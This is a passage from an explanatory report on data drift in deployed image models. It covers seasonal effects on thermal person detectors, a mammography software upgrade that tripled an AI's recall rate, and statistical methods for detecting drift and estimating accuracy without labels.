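| Paving | 0 °C, brightness 73 | 35 °C, brightness 146 |
| Jacket | 10 °C, brightness 146 | 30 °C, brightness 109 |

The summer paving is exactly as bright as the winter jacket, and the person is darker than the ground. A model trained only on winter pictures has no examples of this. According to *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023), cameras that measure absolute temperature avoid the second effect, but they cost more and can lose detail when everything in view is about equally warm. Automatic contrast adjustment can also cause sudden failures. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that a detector can lose a target when the contrast changes and then fail to find it again.

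### Training in February and testing in other months

Nikolov and colleagues trained six models on pictures from February, the coldest month, and tested them on pictures from January (about as cold), April (in the middle of the temperature range) and August (the warmest).

Two of the models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, are object detectors, which draw boxes around people. The team scored them by mAP50, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the people and draws fewer false boxes. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Two other models are autoencoders, which compress a picture and rebuild it. The last two are anomaly detectors. One rebuilds the current frame, and the other predicts it from the previous four. The team scored these last four models by the average squared difference between the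 real picture and the model's version, which should be large when something unusual happens.

| Model, trained on all of February | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (higher is better) | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| Faster R-CNN (higher is better) | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| Simple autoencoder (lower is better) | 0.0042 | 0.0109 | 0.0147 |
| VQVAE2 autoencoder (lower is better) | 0.0021 | 0.0039 | 0.0035 |
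| Anomaly detector, rebuilding (lower is better) | 0.0015 | 0.0041 | 0.0048 |
| Anomaly detector, predicting (lower is better) | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |

YOLOv5 scored 31 points lower in April than in January, and Faster R-CNN 38 points lower. The ageing of the models cannot explain the low August scores, because the August pictures are from 2020 and the training pictures from February 2021. (Johansen and colleagues date the coldest training day to 13 February 2020, but that is three months before their recordings begin.)

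Only the anomaly detector that predicts frames was equally accurate in all three months. Its input includes the previous four frames, which show the same weather as the frame it predicts. This doesn't establish that it would work equally well all year, since the team measured how closely it reproduced the images, not whether it would catch a real incident.

Nikolov and colleagues trained and tested the detectors on only 100 labelled pictures per set, so the scores are rough. They also chose pictures spread widely over dates and temperatures, so unusual days count for more than they would in service. They conclude that training on a whole month made every model better and more stable than training on a single day, but their results for the detectors contradict this. Both detectors did better in all three test months when trained on the coldest day alone. In April, for example, YOLOv5 scored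 0.539 when trained on that day and 0.486 when trained on the whole month.

### The worst month was July

For a public competition in 2022, Johansen and colleagues extended the labels to bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles and tested on every recorded month except February. They used a stricter score that averages over ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%, so the numbers are lower than those above. The table shows their baseline, a standard YOLOv5, and the winning entry, which combined several detectors and used neighbouring frames to confirm weak detections. Both were trained on February images. The weather averages come from Nikolov and colleagues.

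| Month | Baseline | Winner | Temperature | Relative humidity | Sunlight (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.307 | 0.414 | −0.5 °C | 90% | 24 |
| March | 0.285 | 0.373 | 3.8 °C | 84% | 99 |
| April | 0.204 | 0.341 | 4.5 °C | 97% | 67 |
| May | 0.156 | 0.303 | 10.7 °C | 75% | 257 |
| June | 0.154 | 0.293 | 16.4 °C | 71% | 256 |
| July | 0.144 | 0.257 | 12.9 °C | 75% | 270 |
| August | 0.194 | 0.311 | 16.9 °C | 79% | 198 |
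| September | 0.183 | 0.478 | not listed | not listed | not listed |

The winner was far more accurate than the baseline, but both did worst in July and better in August. Their results diverged in September, which was the winner's best month, while the baseline stayed close to its summer level. The original paper lists no weather for September, so there may be little footage from that month, and a small test set could explain the divergence.

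When ranking the entries, Johansen and colleagues gave more weight to months further from February, reasoning that those months had more drift. This weighting would suit a steady decay, but the largest loss did not come in the most distant month, and in a seasonal cycle it need not.

### Which conditions tracked the loss

Temperature and humidity correlated most strongly with performance, while wind direction and rainfall showed little or no correlation. For the simple autoencoder, the correlations with error were 0.68 for temperature and 0.64 for humidity. The correlations were much weaker for the detectors. YOLOv5's accuracy had a correlation of 0.26 with each, so either one alone accounts for only about 7% of the variation in accuracy between pictures. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 0.35 for temperature and 0.46 for humidity. Nikolov and colleagues report these correlations without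 signs, but in the competition results, accuracy fell with higher temperature and rose with higher humidity.

The temperature and humidity effects may be largely the same effect, since relative humidity tends to fall as air warms. Neither fits the monthly averages well. April was less than one degree warmer than March and more humid, so the baseline should have scored about as well, but it dropped eight points. July was cooler than both June and August, yet the baseline scored worst that month.

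Sunlight is another possible explanation, because it heats paving and walls unevenly and was strongest in July. Across the seven months with weather data, the baseline's score correlates at −0.89 with sunlight and −0.82 with temperature. Seven months are too few to choose between the two, and April, which had less sun than March, doesn't fit the sunlight explanation either. Nikolov and colleagues left sunlight out of their analysis to avoid overlapping weather measurements, so part of the effect they found for temperature may be due to sunlight.

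They also describe some of the links as causal, based on Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict another. For the two detectors, temperature passed one of six tests and humidity three of six. This is weak evidence of a cause, because two series that both follow the seasons can predict each other without either affecting the other.

### What a cycle does to a test schedule

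As an example with invented numbers, suppose a detector's accuracy peaks in January at ten points above its average and reaches its low in July at ten points below. Suppose it also has a lasting decline of two points a year.

| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80% | 69.5% | 59% | 68.5% |
| Year 2 | 78% | 67.5% | 57% | 66.5% |
| Year 3 | 76% | 65.5% | 55% | 64.5% |

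An owner who tests every January measures 80%, 78% and 76%. These results show the lasting loss correctly because the season is the same each time. But an owner who needs at least 60% would expect from them that the detector will be good enough for ten years, even though it had already fallen to 59% in the first July.

Another owner tests in January, April and July of the first year and fits a trend. The three results lie exactly on a straight line that falls by 42 points a year, 21 times the true lasting loss. The line predicts an accuracy of 38% for the following January, when it will actually be 78%. The owner can't detect this error from the fit, because the line matches all three results. An owner who started testing in July and finished in January would conclude that the detector was improving by 38 points a year.

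If S is the difference between the best and worst seasons and d is the lasting loss per year, a line from the best season to the worst falls by 2S + d per year, and a line from the worst to the best rises by 2S − d per year. With S at 20 and d at 2, almost all of the slope comes from the season in both cases.

In calendar order, the Aalborg baseline's score fell from 0.307 in January to 0.144 in July. The August score was higher than July's, so the decline did not follow the straight line through the January and July scores, which would reach zero in December. An owner who tested only in January would have seen a score more than twice July's.

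Testing twice a year may not solve this. In the invented series, tests every April and October give accuracies of 69.5%, 68.5%, 67.5% and 66.5%, which show the lasting loss but miss the best and worst seasons. With four evenly spaced tests a year, one always falls within about six weeks of the low point, when accuracy in this example is at most three points above its minimum. Real seasons are less smooth, so an owner who already knows the difficult month should test in that month. Time of day also matters, since a test set of midday pictures would miss any weakness at night.

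To measure lasting change, the owner can compare each month with the same month a year earlier. In the invented series, the two July results differ by two points, which correctly measures the lasting change. With real weather, one unusually hot July could look like decay, so comparing several months or matching pictures taken in similar conditions is safer. Matching on temperature alone would probably not be enough, because temperature accounts for little of YOLOv5's variation.

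The Aalborg footage doesn't allow a comparison between years, because it runs from 14 May 2020 to 30 April 2021, so no calendar date occurs twice. Its successor, *LTDv2* (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025), seems to have the same limit. It contains more than a million frames with almost seven million annotations, but the labels from the 2022 competition already added up to 6.87 million, so it probably uses the same footage.

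### Adding other seasons to the training data

Nikolov and colleagues tried to detect the change of season without labels. They trained two outlier detectors on February's weather, the day–night cycle and the simple autoencoder's error, then looked for the first week with many outliers. This led them to 5 March. They labelled 100 pictures from the following week and retrained the detectors on February and March together.

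| Model and training data | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, February | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| YOLOv5, February and March | 0.869 | 0.664 | 0.611 |
| Faster R-CNN, February | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| Faster R-CNN, February and March | 0.699 | 0.391 | 0.338 |

The extra week helped YOLOv5 most in April, by 18 points. It also raised the January score by almost eight points, although January resembles February, so some of the gain probably comes from having 200 training pictures instead of 100. The team did not report results for a model trained on 200 February pictures, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the larger training set.

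Recent detectors' scores still vary with the season. Zaben and Islam (2026), in *Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection*, adapted a newer detector, YOLOv11m, to thermal images by removing the colour changes normally added during training and keeping the brightness changes. On LTDv2, it scored 0.505 overall, with 0.610 in February and 0.438 in April. They varied the brightness to imitate both an ageing sensor and a changing scene temperature, but LTDv2 has no repeated season, so the results cannot show which of the two this helped with.

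*Robust Thermal Image Object Detection via Appearance-Guided Mixture of Experts* (Aakerberg, Nasrollahi and Moeslund, 2026) describes a detector that divides the work among specialised subnetworks and chooses between them according to how each image looks. The paper reports that it had the highest peak accuracy of the detectors compared and a more consistent ranking from month to month. A detector can keep its rank while every competitor also loses accuracy in the same month, so an owner also needs the monthly scores. The latest competition on LTDv2 scored entries by month as well as overall, and *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026) still found month-dependent failures among the 14 teams that reached the final test.

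## A mammography software upgrade that tripled an AI's recall rate

An upgrade to an X-ray machine changes its images abruptly, and the change usually lasts. The best-documented case comes from the breast screening service of NHS Grampian in north-east Scotland. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) report running Mia version 2.0.1, a commercial cancer detector from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on mammograms the service took from April 2016 to March 2019. The study was retrospective, so Mia's output did not affect anyone's care. It covered 55,916 screening visits, at which the service had recalled 5.0% of the women and found 450 cancers.

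All five of the service's X-ray machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and the team knew of no differences between them at the start. Mia stayed the same throughout. It gives each woman's images a score between 0 and 1, and Kheiron's preset threshold for recall was 0.1117.

### The order of events

At the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women. Nobody had evaluated it on this model of machine before, so the team gave Kheiron 16,204 screens with their outcomes, and the company calculated a new threshold of 0.2938 for the site. With that threshold, the monthly recall rates jumped suddenly on four of the machines, at different dates. The image headers, which store technical data about each image, showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Kheiron then calculated a separate threshold for each version.

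| Threshold | Screens | Mia's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1117 (preset) | All | 47.7% |
| 0.2938 (one for the site) | Software 1.7 | 8.3% to 13.2%, by month |
| 0.2938 (one for the site) | Software 1.8 | 23.8% to 38.6%, by month |
| 0.2712 for version 1.7, 0.4319 for version 1.8 | All except those used to set the thresholds | 13.0% |

On the screens in the last row, the preset threshold gave a recall rate of 48.3%, which is the figure in the paper's abstract.

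Most of the problem behind Mia's 47.7% recall rate existed before the upgrade. A reader could easily conclude that the upgrade caused it, because the paper's key points mention the upgrade just before the rate's fall to 13.0%. Only 10,256 of the 55,916 screens came after an upgrade. Even if Mia had flagged all of those, it must have flagged at least 36% of the earlier ones to reach 47.7% overall.

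A likely reason is that Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system had different recall rates on the same older and newer Hologic models.

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) later described the same case differently. It reports a fourfold rise in recalls that returned to normal levels once the threshold was adjusted. The original paper reports a threefold rise, and the adjusted rate of 13.0% was still more than twice the first human reader's 5.4%. The original also gives the software version as 1.8, while the audit gives it as 1.10.0.412, which matters to a hospital checking whether its machines are affected.

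It is also unclear what changed in the images. Mackenzie and colleagues say the upgrade altered image sharpness, but sharpness is not among the changes they list for version 1.10.0.412, which include a higher dose for small breasts and a new treatment of the breast's edge. De Vries and colleagues say only that the upgrade included several enhancements that may affect the images.

### How strong the evidence is

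The machines were upgraded on different dates, which is good evidence that the software caused the rise. A change in the women being screened would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. Cancer was also no more common after the upgrades, when screening found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 8.4 before.

The human readers performed about as well after the upgrades as before. The first reader's sensitivity was 85.4% before and 87.9% after, and specificity went from 95.1% to 95.6%. A service that monitored only its radiologists' recall rates would therefore not have noticed that Mia's had tripled.

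The evidence that the new thresholds restored Mia's accuracy is weaker. The team estimates that Unit 4 was upgraded in September 2016, two other machines in February and March 2019, and the last in May 2019, after the evaluation period ended but before the team stopped collecting images in March 2020. Most of the post-upgrade screens in the accuracy figures must therefore come from Unit 4. With the new thresholds, the recall rate clearly recovered. Mia recalled 12.9% of women imaged on Unit 4, compared with 11.9% of those imaged on Unit 3, which kept the old software throughout the evaluation. Mia's sensitivity on Unit 4 was 83.9%, the lowest of the five machines, but this is based on only 31 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval of 66% to 95% is too wide to tell whether sensitivity recovered.

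### Why recalibration stopped at 13%

Kheiron chose the threshold p that minimises

|TPR(p) − 1 + FPR(p)|,

where TPR is the sensitivity and FPR is one minus the specificity. The expression is zero when sensitivity and specificity are equal. Screening services don't aim for that balance. The first reader had a sensitivity of 86.1% and a specificity of 95.2%, whereas Mia with its new thresholds had 91.4% and 87.6%. Since fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, a specificity of 87.6% means recalling at least 12% of all women, however stable the equipment is.

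The remaining excess therefore comes largely from the vendor's choice of target. In the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, recall with AI across six studies was 0.95 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.12). The review similarly attributes the differences between programmes to where they set the threshold and how they settle disagreements between readers.

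With the new thresholds, Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, while the first reader had flagged 261. But Mia recalled 5,896 women and the reader recalled 2,446, which is 3,450 more recalls for 16 more cancers. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which screening had missed and were diagnosed before the next visit. Flagging 13% of these women at random would have caught about 18, so Mia was detecting some real signs of disease. But not all 47 flags would have led to an earlier diagnosis. In 15 of these cases, the service's readers could see no lesion on the original images even in hindsight, and a doctor who sees nothing may overrule the AI.

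Blum and colleagues found a similar limit in Switzerland. Setting a separate threshold for each make of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third, but the radiologists would still have had at least twice as many cases to discuss as they do now.

### How a small change in the images can triple recalls

Mia may have remained just as good at telling cancers from healthy breasts after the upgrade. In the earlier example of two bell curves, centring the cancer scores 2.33 standard deviations above the healthy ones gives an AUC of 0.95, the value that de Vries and colleagues measured for Mia. With the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the healthy scores, the model recalls 10% of healthy women.

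New image processing then raises every score by 0.76 standard deviations. The table shows the results for 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. In the last row, every score falls by the same amount instead.

| | Healthy women recalled | Cancers recalled | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 992 | 68 | 10.6% |
| Scores rise, old threshold | 2,976 | 77 | 30.5% |
| Scores rise, threshold raised to match | 992 | 68 | 10.6% |
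| Scores fall, old threshold | 206 | 49 | 2.5% |

The recall rate triples because many healthy women had scores just below the threshold. Raising the threshold by the same 0.76 standard deviations undoes the change completely. A fall in scores would be more dangerous, because the model would miss 19 more cancers while its lower recall rate looked like an improvement.

Real scores probably don't move this uniformly. De Vries and colleagues do not give a separate AUC for each software version, so Mia may also have become worse at ranking the images.

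### Realigning the scores without labels

Kheiron needed screens with known outcomes to set the new thresholds, and a hospital may wait years for those outcomes. Roschewitz and colleagues, whose team included Kheiron staff, call their realignment method unsupervised prediction alignment. It avoids the wait because it needs only the model's scores. They tested it on a research model of their own, not on Mia.

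The owner needs a reference set of scores from the images used to choose the threshold, and a recent set from the changed machine. For each set, the software calculates the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of scores below any value. It then fits a series of straight-line segments that map each new score to the reference score with the same share below it. For example, if 90% of the reference scores are below 0.27 and 90% of the new scores are below 0.43, a new score of 0.43 becomes 0.27. The software applies this mapping to the score of every later image from that machine, and the threshold stays the same.

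In the team's simulated upgrade, this quickly restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity. The simulation included 250 women a week and refitted the mapping each week using the previous two weeks' scores. The mapping therefore doesn't correct for an upgrade in the first week, uses a mixture of old and new scores in the second, and uses only scores from new images from the third. An owner who knows the upgrade date can avoid the mixture by discarding the older scores.

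Roschewitz and colleagues found that 250 recent cases were enough to correct the balance and that 500 gave nearly the best results. They note that many screening sites collect 500 cases within days, but each machine needs its own mapping. The Grampian machines averaged fewer than 100 women a week each, so collecting 250 cases on one machine would take about three weeks.

Unlike moving the threshold, realigning the scores keeps the meaning of each score roughly the same. The team measured this with the expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability of cancer and the share of cases that turn out to be cancer. The error was 0.13 on the reference images and 0.29 on images from a new scanner. Realignment reduced the error on the new scanner's images to 0.14. But it doesn't change the order of the scores, so it cannot repair a model that has become worse at ranking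 images.

### When the patients change as well

Matching the two distributions forces the share of people above the threshold back to its old value. This is right if only the scanner has changed, but it can do harm if more of the patients are ill.

In a hypothetical clinic with the same two bell curves, 10% of patients have cancer and the threshold's sensitivity and specificity are both 87.8%, so the model flags 19.8% of patients. If the share with cancer doubles to 20% and the scanner stays the same, the model should flag 27.3%. Realignment pushes this back to 19.8%, and sensitivity falls to 76.8%. Among 10,000 patients, the model would miss about 464 cancers instead of 245.

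The risk is much smaller in screening. If the share of women with cancer doubled from 0.8% to 1.6%, the same calculation gives a loss of only about 0.6 points of sensitivity, because nearly all of the scores would still come from healthy women. A change in the women's ages or breast density could do more damage if it altered the scores of healthy women too.

Roschewitz and colleagues suggest resampling the reference set when the new prevalence is known. They also suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction, so that someone can check for other causes. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes using the same method as an alarm for changes in prevalence, since realignment changes nothing when the distributions already match. But a new scanner would also set it off, so the owner would still have to find the cause.

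Pathologists can separate the two causes more directly because they can scan one tissue slide on several scanners, so any difference between the images must come from the scanners. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a correction learned from such pairs brought pathology models' numerical descriptions of the same tissue 16% to 39% closer together. A screening service can't X-ray women twice just to calibrate software. It could make a similar comparison by processing the same raw X-ray data with the old and new software, if the manufacturer allowed it, but Mackenzie and colleagues note that services rarely keep raw data for long.

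### How often the equipment changes

Mackenzie and colleagues collected header data from 498 mammography systems across the UK between January 2023 and February 2024. The systems included seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the manufacturer's standard X-ray dose and others up to 150%, which affects how grainy the images are.

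The team also followed 26 Hologic machines that one medical physics department tested between 2011 and 2024. Between two and six software versions were in use at once. One version stayed in use for ten years, and others for only one or two. An annual test could easily come many months after such a change begins, so a software upgrade is a better reason to re-test than a set date.

Mackenzie and colleagues found up to five combinations of image-processing settings within a group of related Hologic versions, so tracking the version number is not enough. They also warn that manufacturers' notes on an upgrade may be incomplete, and that a hospital sometimes cannot reverse an upgrade. The audit shows how often a step change in an AI's scores could occur. It did not run any AI on the images, so it can't show how often a step change does occur, and many upgrades may make no difference to the scores.

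### A vendor's report of a stable year

*Model Drift Analysis in Real-World Use of an AI Breast Cancer Screening Software* (Onieva, Louis and colleagues, 2022) reports no visible drift over a year. DeepHealth, the software's vendor, conducted and published the analysis, which covers 303,222 examinations at 66 US clinical settings from May 2021 to April 2022. Nearly all were tomosynthesis, a type of mammography that combines X-rays from several angles. At each of the software's three thresholds, the share of examinations flagged as suspicious stayed within a range of 1.5 percentage points from month to month.

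The result makes a large shift across all the sites unlikely, but a large shift at one site could go unnoticed because the analysis pools them. If the 66 sites were equally busy and the flagged share at one of them rose from 10% to 30%, the overall share would rise by only 0.3 points. Four such sites would raise it by 1.2 points, which is within the range that Onieva and colleagues describe as stable. The Grampian step was visible because the team plotted each machine separately.

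The analysis also measured only how many women the software flagged, not whether it was right. It would miss a change in which women the software flagged if the number stayed the same.

### When the vendor updates the AI

An update to the AI can have that effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial product, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. All the images came from one model of Siemens machine, so the differences in results come from the AI. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning high risk.

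| Share scored 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers (200) | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Radiologists' false alarms (3,071) | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The newer version was better overall, with an AUC of 0.976 for cancers found at screening, up from 0.949. The number of these cancers that scored 7 or below fell from 32 to 10, which matters most to a programme that gives low-scoring examinations less human attention.

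The number of interval cancers with a score of 10 fell by only one, from 90 to 89, but 23 cancers rose to a score of 10 and 24 dropped below it. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to 10 and 11 dropped below it. Both radiologists had found at least intermediate suspicion of cancer in three of those 11. As with SenseTime's face recognition upgrade, the average improved but some results got worse. A hospital that monitored only the share of high scores would have seen a rise of 0.6 percentage points and might not have noticed the update.

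Evidence can also describe a version that is no longer in use. Slides by Vejborg (2026) present a simulation of Transpara 1.7.0 on 114,421 Danish examinations and report that the capital region's programme now uses version 2.1.0-B. In Germany, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* used version 1.7.3 without recalibrating it, citing the manufacturer's statement that the algorithm was the same as in version 1.7.0.

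A hospital can test an AI update more easily than an equipment upgrade, since it can run both versions of the AI on the same stored mammograms before switching. If those mammograms are a few years old, most of the cancers are already known, including interval cancers. The comparison should list the cancers each version would miss, as well as the totals. It should also use images from every machine and mammography software version in use, because an AI update that improves results on one machine may need a different threshold on another.

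## Chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived, and monitoring without labels

Most changes in a hospital's patients have no recorded date, unlike a scanner upgrade. The hospital can look for them without diagnoses by comparing recent images with older ones. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tried this on chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived.

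### A steady AUC through the first wave

The collection holds 239,235 X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken from January 2016 to December 2020. The model estimates the probability of each of 14 findings. Kore and colleagues trained it further on 10,000 of the hospital's images from the first half of 2016, so those images were almost four years old when the pandemic began. The labels came from software that extracts the findings from radiologists' reports.

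The study compared three detectors. The image detector uses an autoencoder to compress each X-ray into 512 numbers. The output detector uses only the model's 14 probabilities, an approach called black box shift detection that builds on *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). The combined detector uses both sets of numbers. Each detector compares two samples of images and returns a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed.

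To study the pandemic, the team drew 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with 30 days between them, and moved both periods forward through the data. The model's AUC, averaged over the findings, barely changed during the first wave. The combined detector flagged the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay. The sampling method explains some of the delay, because two weeks after a change begins, a 30-day sample still consists mostly of images from before the change.

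The steady AUC is weak evidence that the model coped well. The labelling software dates from 2019 and has no category for COVID-19, so the test did not measure whether the model recognised the new disease. Averaging also hides a loss on a single finding. If the AUC for pneumonia fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and the other 13 findings stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.01. The labels themselves may also have shifted if radiologists began to word their reports differently.

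The alarm is just as hard to interpret, because either of two changes in March 2020 could have set off the detector. Kore and colleagues report that cloudy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, became frequent, and that fewer people came to hospital with other illnesses.

### Which patients changed, and how many images there were

The team also created artificial shifts between samples of 4,000 images each. For what they call a 30% increase in older patients, they drew 70% of the second sample as before and filled the rest with older patients. The combined detector responded to a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but responded to increases in patients over 65 or inpatients only at 30%.

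The difference is smaller than it sounds. Young adults made up 6% of patients, so a 5% increase by this method raises their share to 10.7%. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, and a 30% increase raises their share to 73.4%. The detector therefore needed a change of about 11 percentage points for older patients and at most 5 for younger ones, which makes the ratio just over two instead of six. Kore and colleagues suspected that changes in rare groups were easier to detect, but changes in inpatients (57% of patients) were easier to detect than changes in outpatients (19%). They found no explanation and warn that a detector could overlook changes that affect particular groups.

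Sample size mattered at least as much. With 500 images per sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when the team increased the share of men by 50%. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 at an increase of 40%, which would take the share of men from 50% to 70% if half the patients were men to begin with. A clinic that takes 20 chest X-rays a day would need 200 days to collect 4,000, and its staff would notice such a change before then. Since the pandemic test used only 500 images per sample, the shift it detected must have been large.

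The usual accuracy measures were even less sensitive. When the team added patients from one hospital site, the average AUC, precision, recall and other overall scores changed by less than 3%. Scores for individual findings changed more but were noisy.

### How a detector works, step by step

The detectors reduce each image to a short list of numbers and then test whether two samples of those lists differ. The reduction is necessary because a 224-by-224-pixel X-ray contains about 50,000 numbers, most of them unrelated to the change of interest. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several versions of this procedure in *Failing Loudly* and found that it worked best when a pre-trained classifier did the reduction.

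The owner then chooses a reference window and a recent window to compare with it. In the pandemic test, both windows moved, and their midpoints were about 60 days apart. If a population changes steadily over five years, such a test measures only about a thirtieth of the change at a time and may never detect it. A fixed reference window lets the difference build up, but images from January will also differ from images from July because of the seasons. Using a whole year of images as the reference reduces that problem.

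Next, the software measures how far apart the windows are. Kore and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in its squared form is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are images from the reference window, y and y′ are images from the recent window, and k is the similarity between two images, which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between their features grows. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference window, 0.62 within the recent window and 0.55 between the two. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If nothing had changed, the three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be near zero.

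The software runs a permutation test to judge whether a distance of 0.12 is large. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) pool 200 reference images and 200 recent ones, shuffle them into two random groups of 200 and recalculate the distance. They do this 999 times. If b of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. With b = 19, the p-value is 0.02, and a detector with the usual cut-off of 0.05 raises an alarm.

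A detector that runs every week will raise false alarms by chance. At a cut-off of 0.05, the probability of at least one in a year of 52 independent tests is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/52 = 0.00096. But with 999 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the corrected detector could never raise an alarm, however much the images changed. The owner would need at least 1,039 shuffles, and preferably several thousand. The stricter cut-off also makes real shifts harder to detect, so the owner needs more images per window or has to test less often.

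When several tests run at once, such as one for each of 14 findings, Holm's method loses less sensitivity. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/14, the next smallest with 0.05/13 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Studies of monitoring often don't correct for multiple tests. Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values, and neither did Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation with stored X-rays and two commercial AI products at two NHS trusts. Their team includes staff of Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform. They used control charts to track how often each product reported each finding, and four findings set off an alarm. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the products had 20 findings between them, each with one chart for increases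 and another for decreases, we would expect about two false alarms from the 40 charts.

The platform also flagged 78 of 898 X-rays at one trust as unusual. Most of them had real faults, such as a badly positioned patient, so the method looks useful for quality control. But we can't judge drift from the number flagged, because Luis and colleagues set the threshold slightly above the value that 90% of the same images fell below. That rule will flag nearly 10% of almost any collection.

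### Alarms about changes that affect no output

Even a correct alarm may concern something the model ignores. Badea and colleagues demonstrated this with two public chest X-ray models. The last layer of each model calculates its outputs as

z = Wh + b,

where h is a list of 1,024 features, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. If a change δ in the features satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b equals Wh + b and no output changes. Both models have 18 outputs, of which only 11 are active, so the features can move in 1,013 independent directions without affecting any of them.

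The team moved the features in such directions six times. A detector that monitored the features raised an alarm every time, and one that monitored the outputs never did. The feature alarms detected real shifts, but these shifts did not affect accuracy because every patient would have received the same result as before.

They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes of contrast. Across the two models, the feature detector responded to 97% of the alterations and the output detector to 52%. They also tested which signals predicted damage to the models' performance, measured by the change in Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The average movement of the model's probabilities predicted this change with a typical error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a simple guess based on the average damage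 from other kinds of alteration. Neither of the two feature signals did significantly better than that guess.

Which signal predicts best depends on the kind of damage, though. When the team measured loss of AUC instead, one of the feature signals predicted it best, and the movement of the probabilities did worse than the simple guess. This makes sense because probabilities can move without changing how the model ranks the images, and AUC depends only on that ranking.

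The alterations were artificial, and the two models had AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the team's own minimum of 0.75. Badea and colleagues therefore repeated the work with two other types of network, both above 0.75. The feature detector again responded to all six inert changes and the output detector to none. The team also deliberately shifted these networks' outputs. The feature detector missed all six shifts, including four that worsened the Brier score, so a feature detector can miss worsening predictions as well as flag changes that don't affect them.

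### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A drift alarm doesn't show how much accuracy the model has lost. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) argue that drift detection is a poor measure of a shift's effect and that performance should be estimated directly. Their work uses tabular data rather than images.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is a simple way to do this for images. It comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a model classifies ten labelled images with these confidences:

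0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58.

It is right on eight of the ten. ATC looks for a threshold that 80% of the confidences exceed, and 0.70 will do. It doesn't matter which eight answers were right, since the method only matches the proportion. The model then gives ten new, unlabelled images these confidences:

0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.79, 0.72, 0.69, 0.64, 0.60, 0.55.

Six of them exceed 0.70, so ATC estimates the new accuracy at 60%.

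Other methods give different accuracy estimates for the same images. Some use the average confidence on the new images, 0.767, as the estimate. The "difference of confidences" method subtracts the fall in average confidence, from 0.838 to 0.767, from the known accuracy of 80%, which gives 73%. The estimates range from 60% to 77%, and without labels nobody can tell which is closest to the true accuracy.

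Garg and colleagues compared the methods on labeled datasets. The table shows the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after they calibrated the model's confidence on the original data. Here ATC uses entropy, a related measure of how certain the model is. In the "disagreement" column, the estimated error rate is the share of images on which two separately trained models disagree.

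| New images | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
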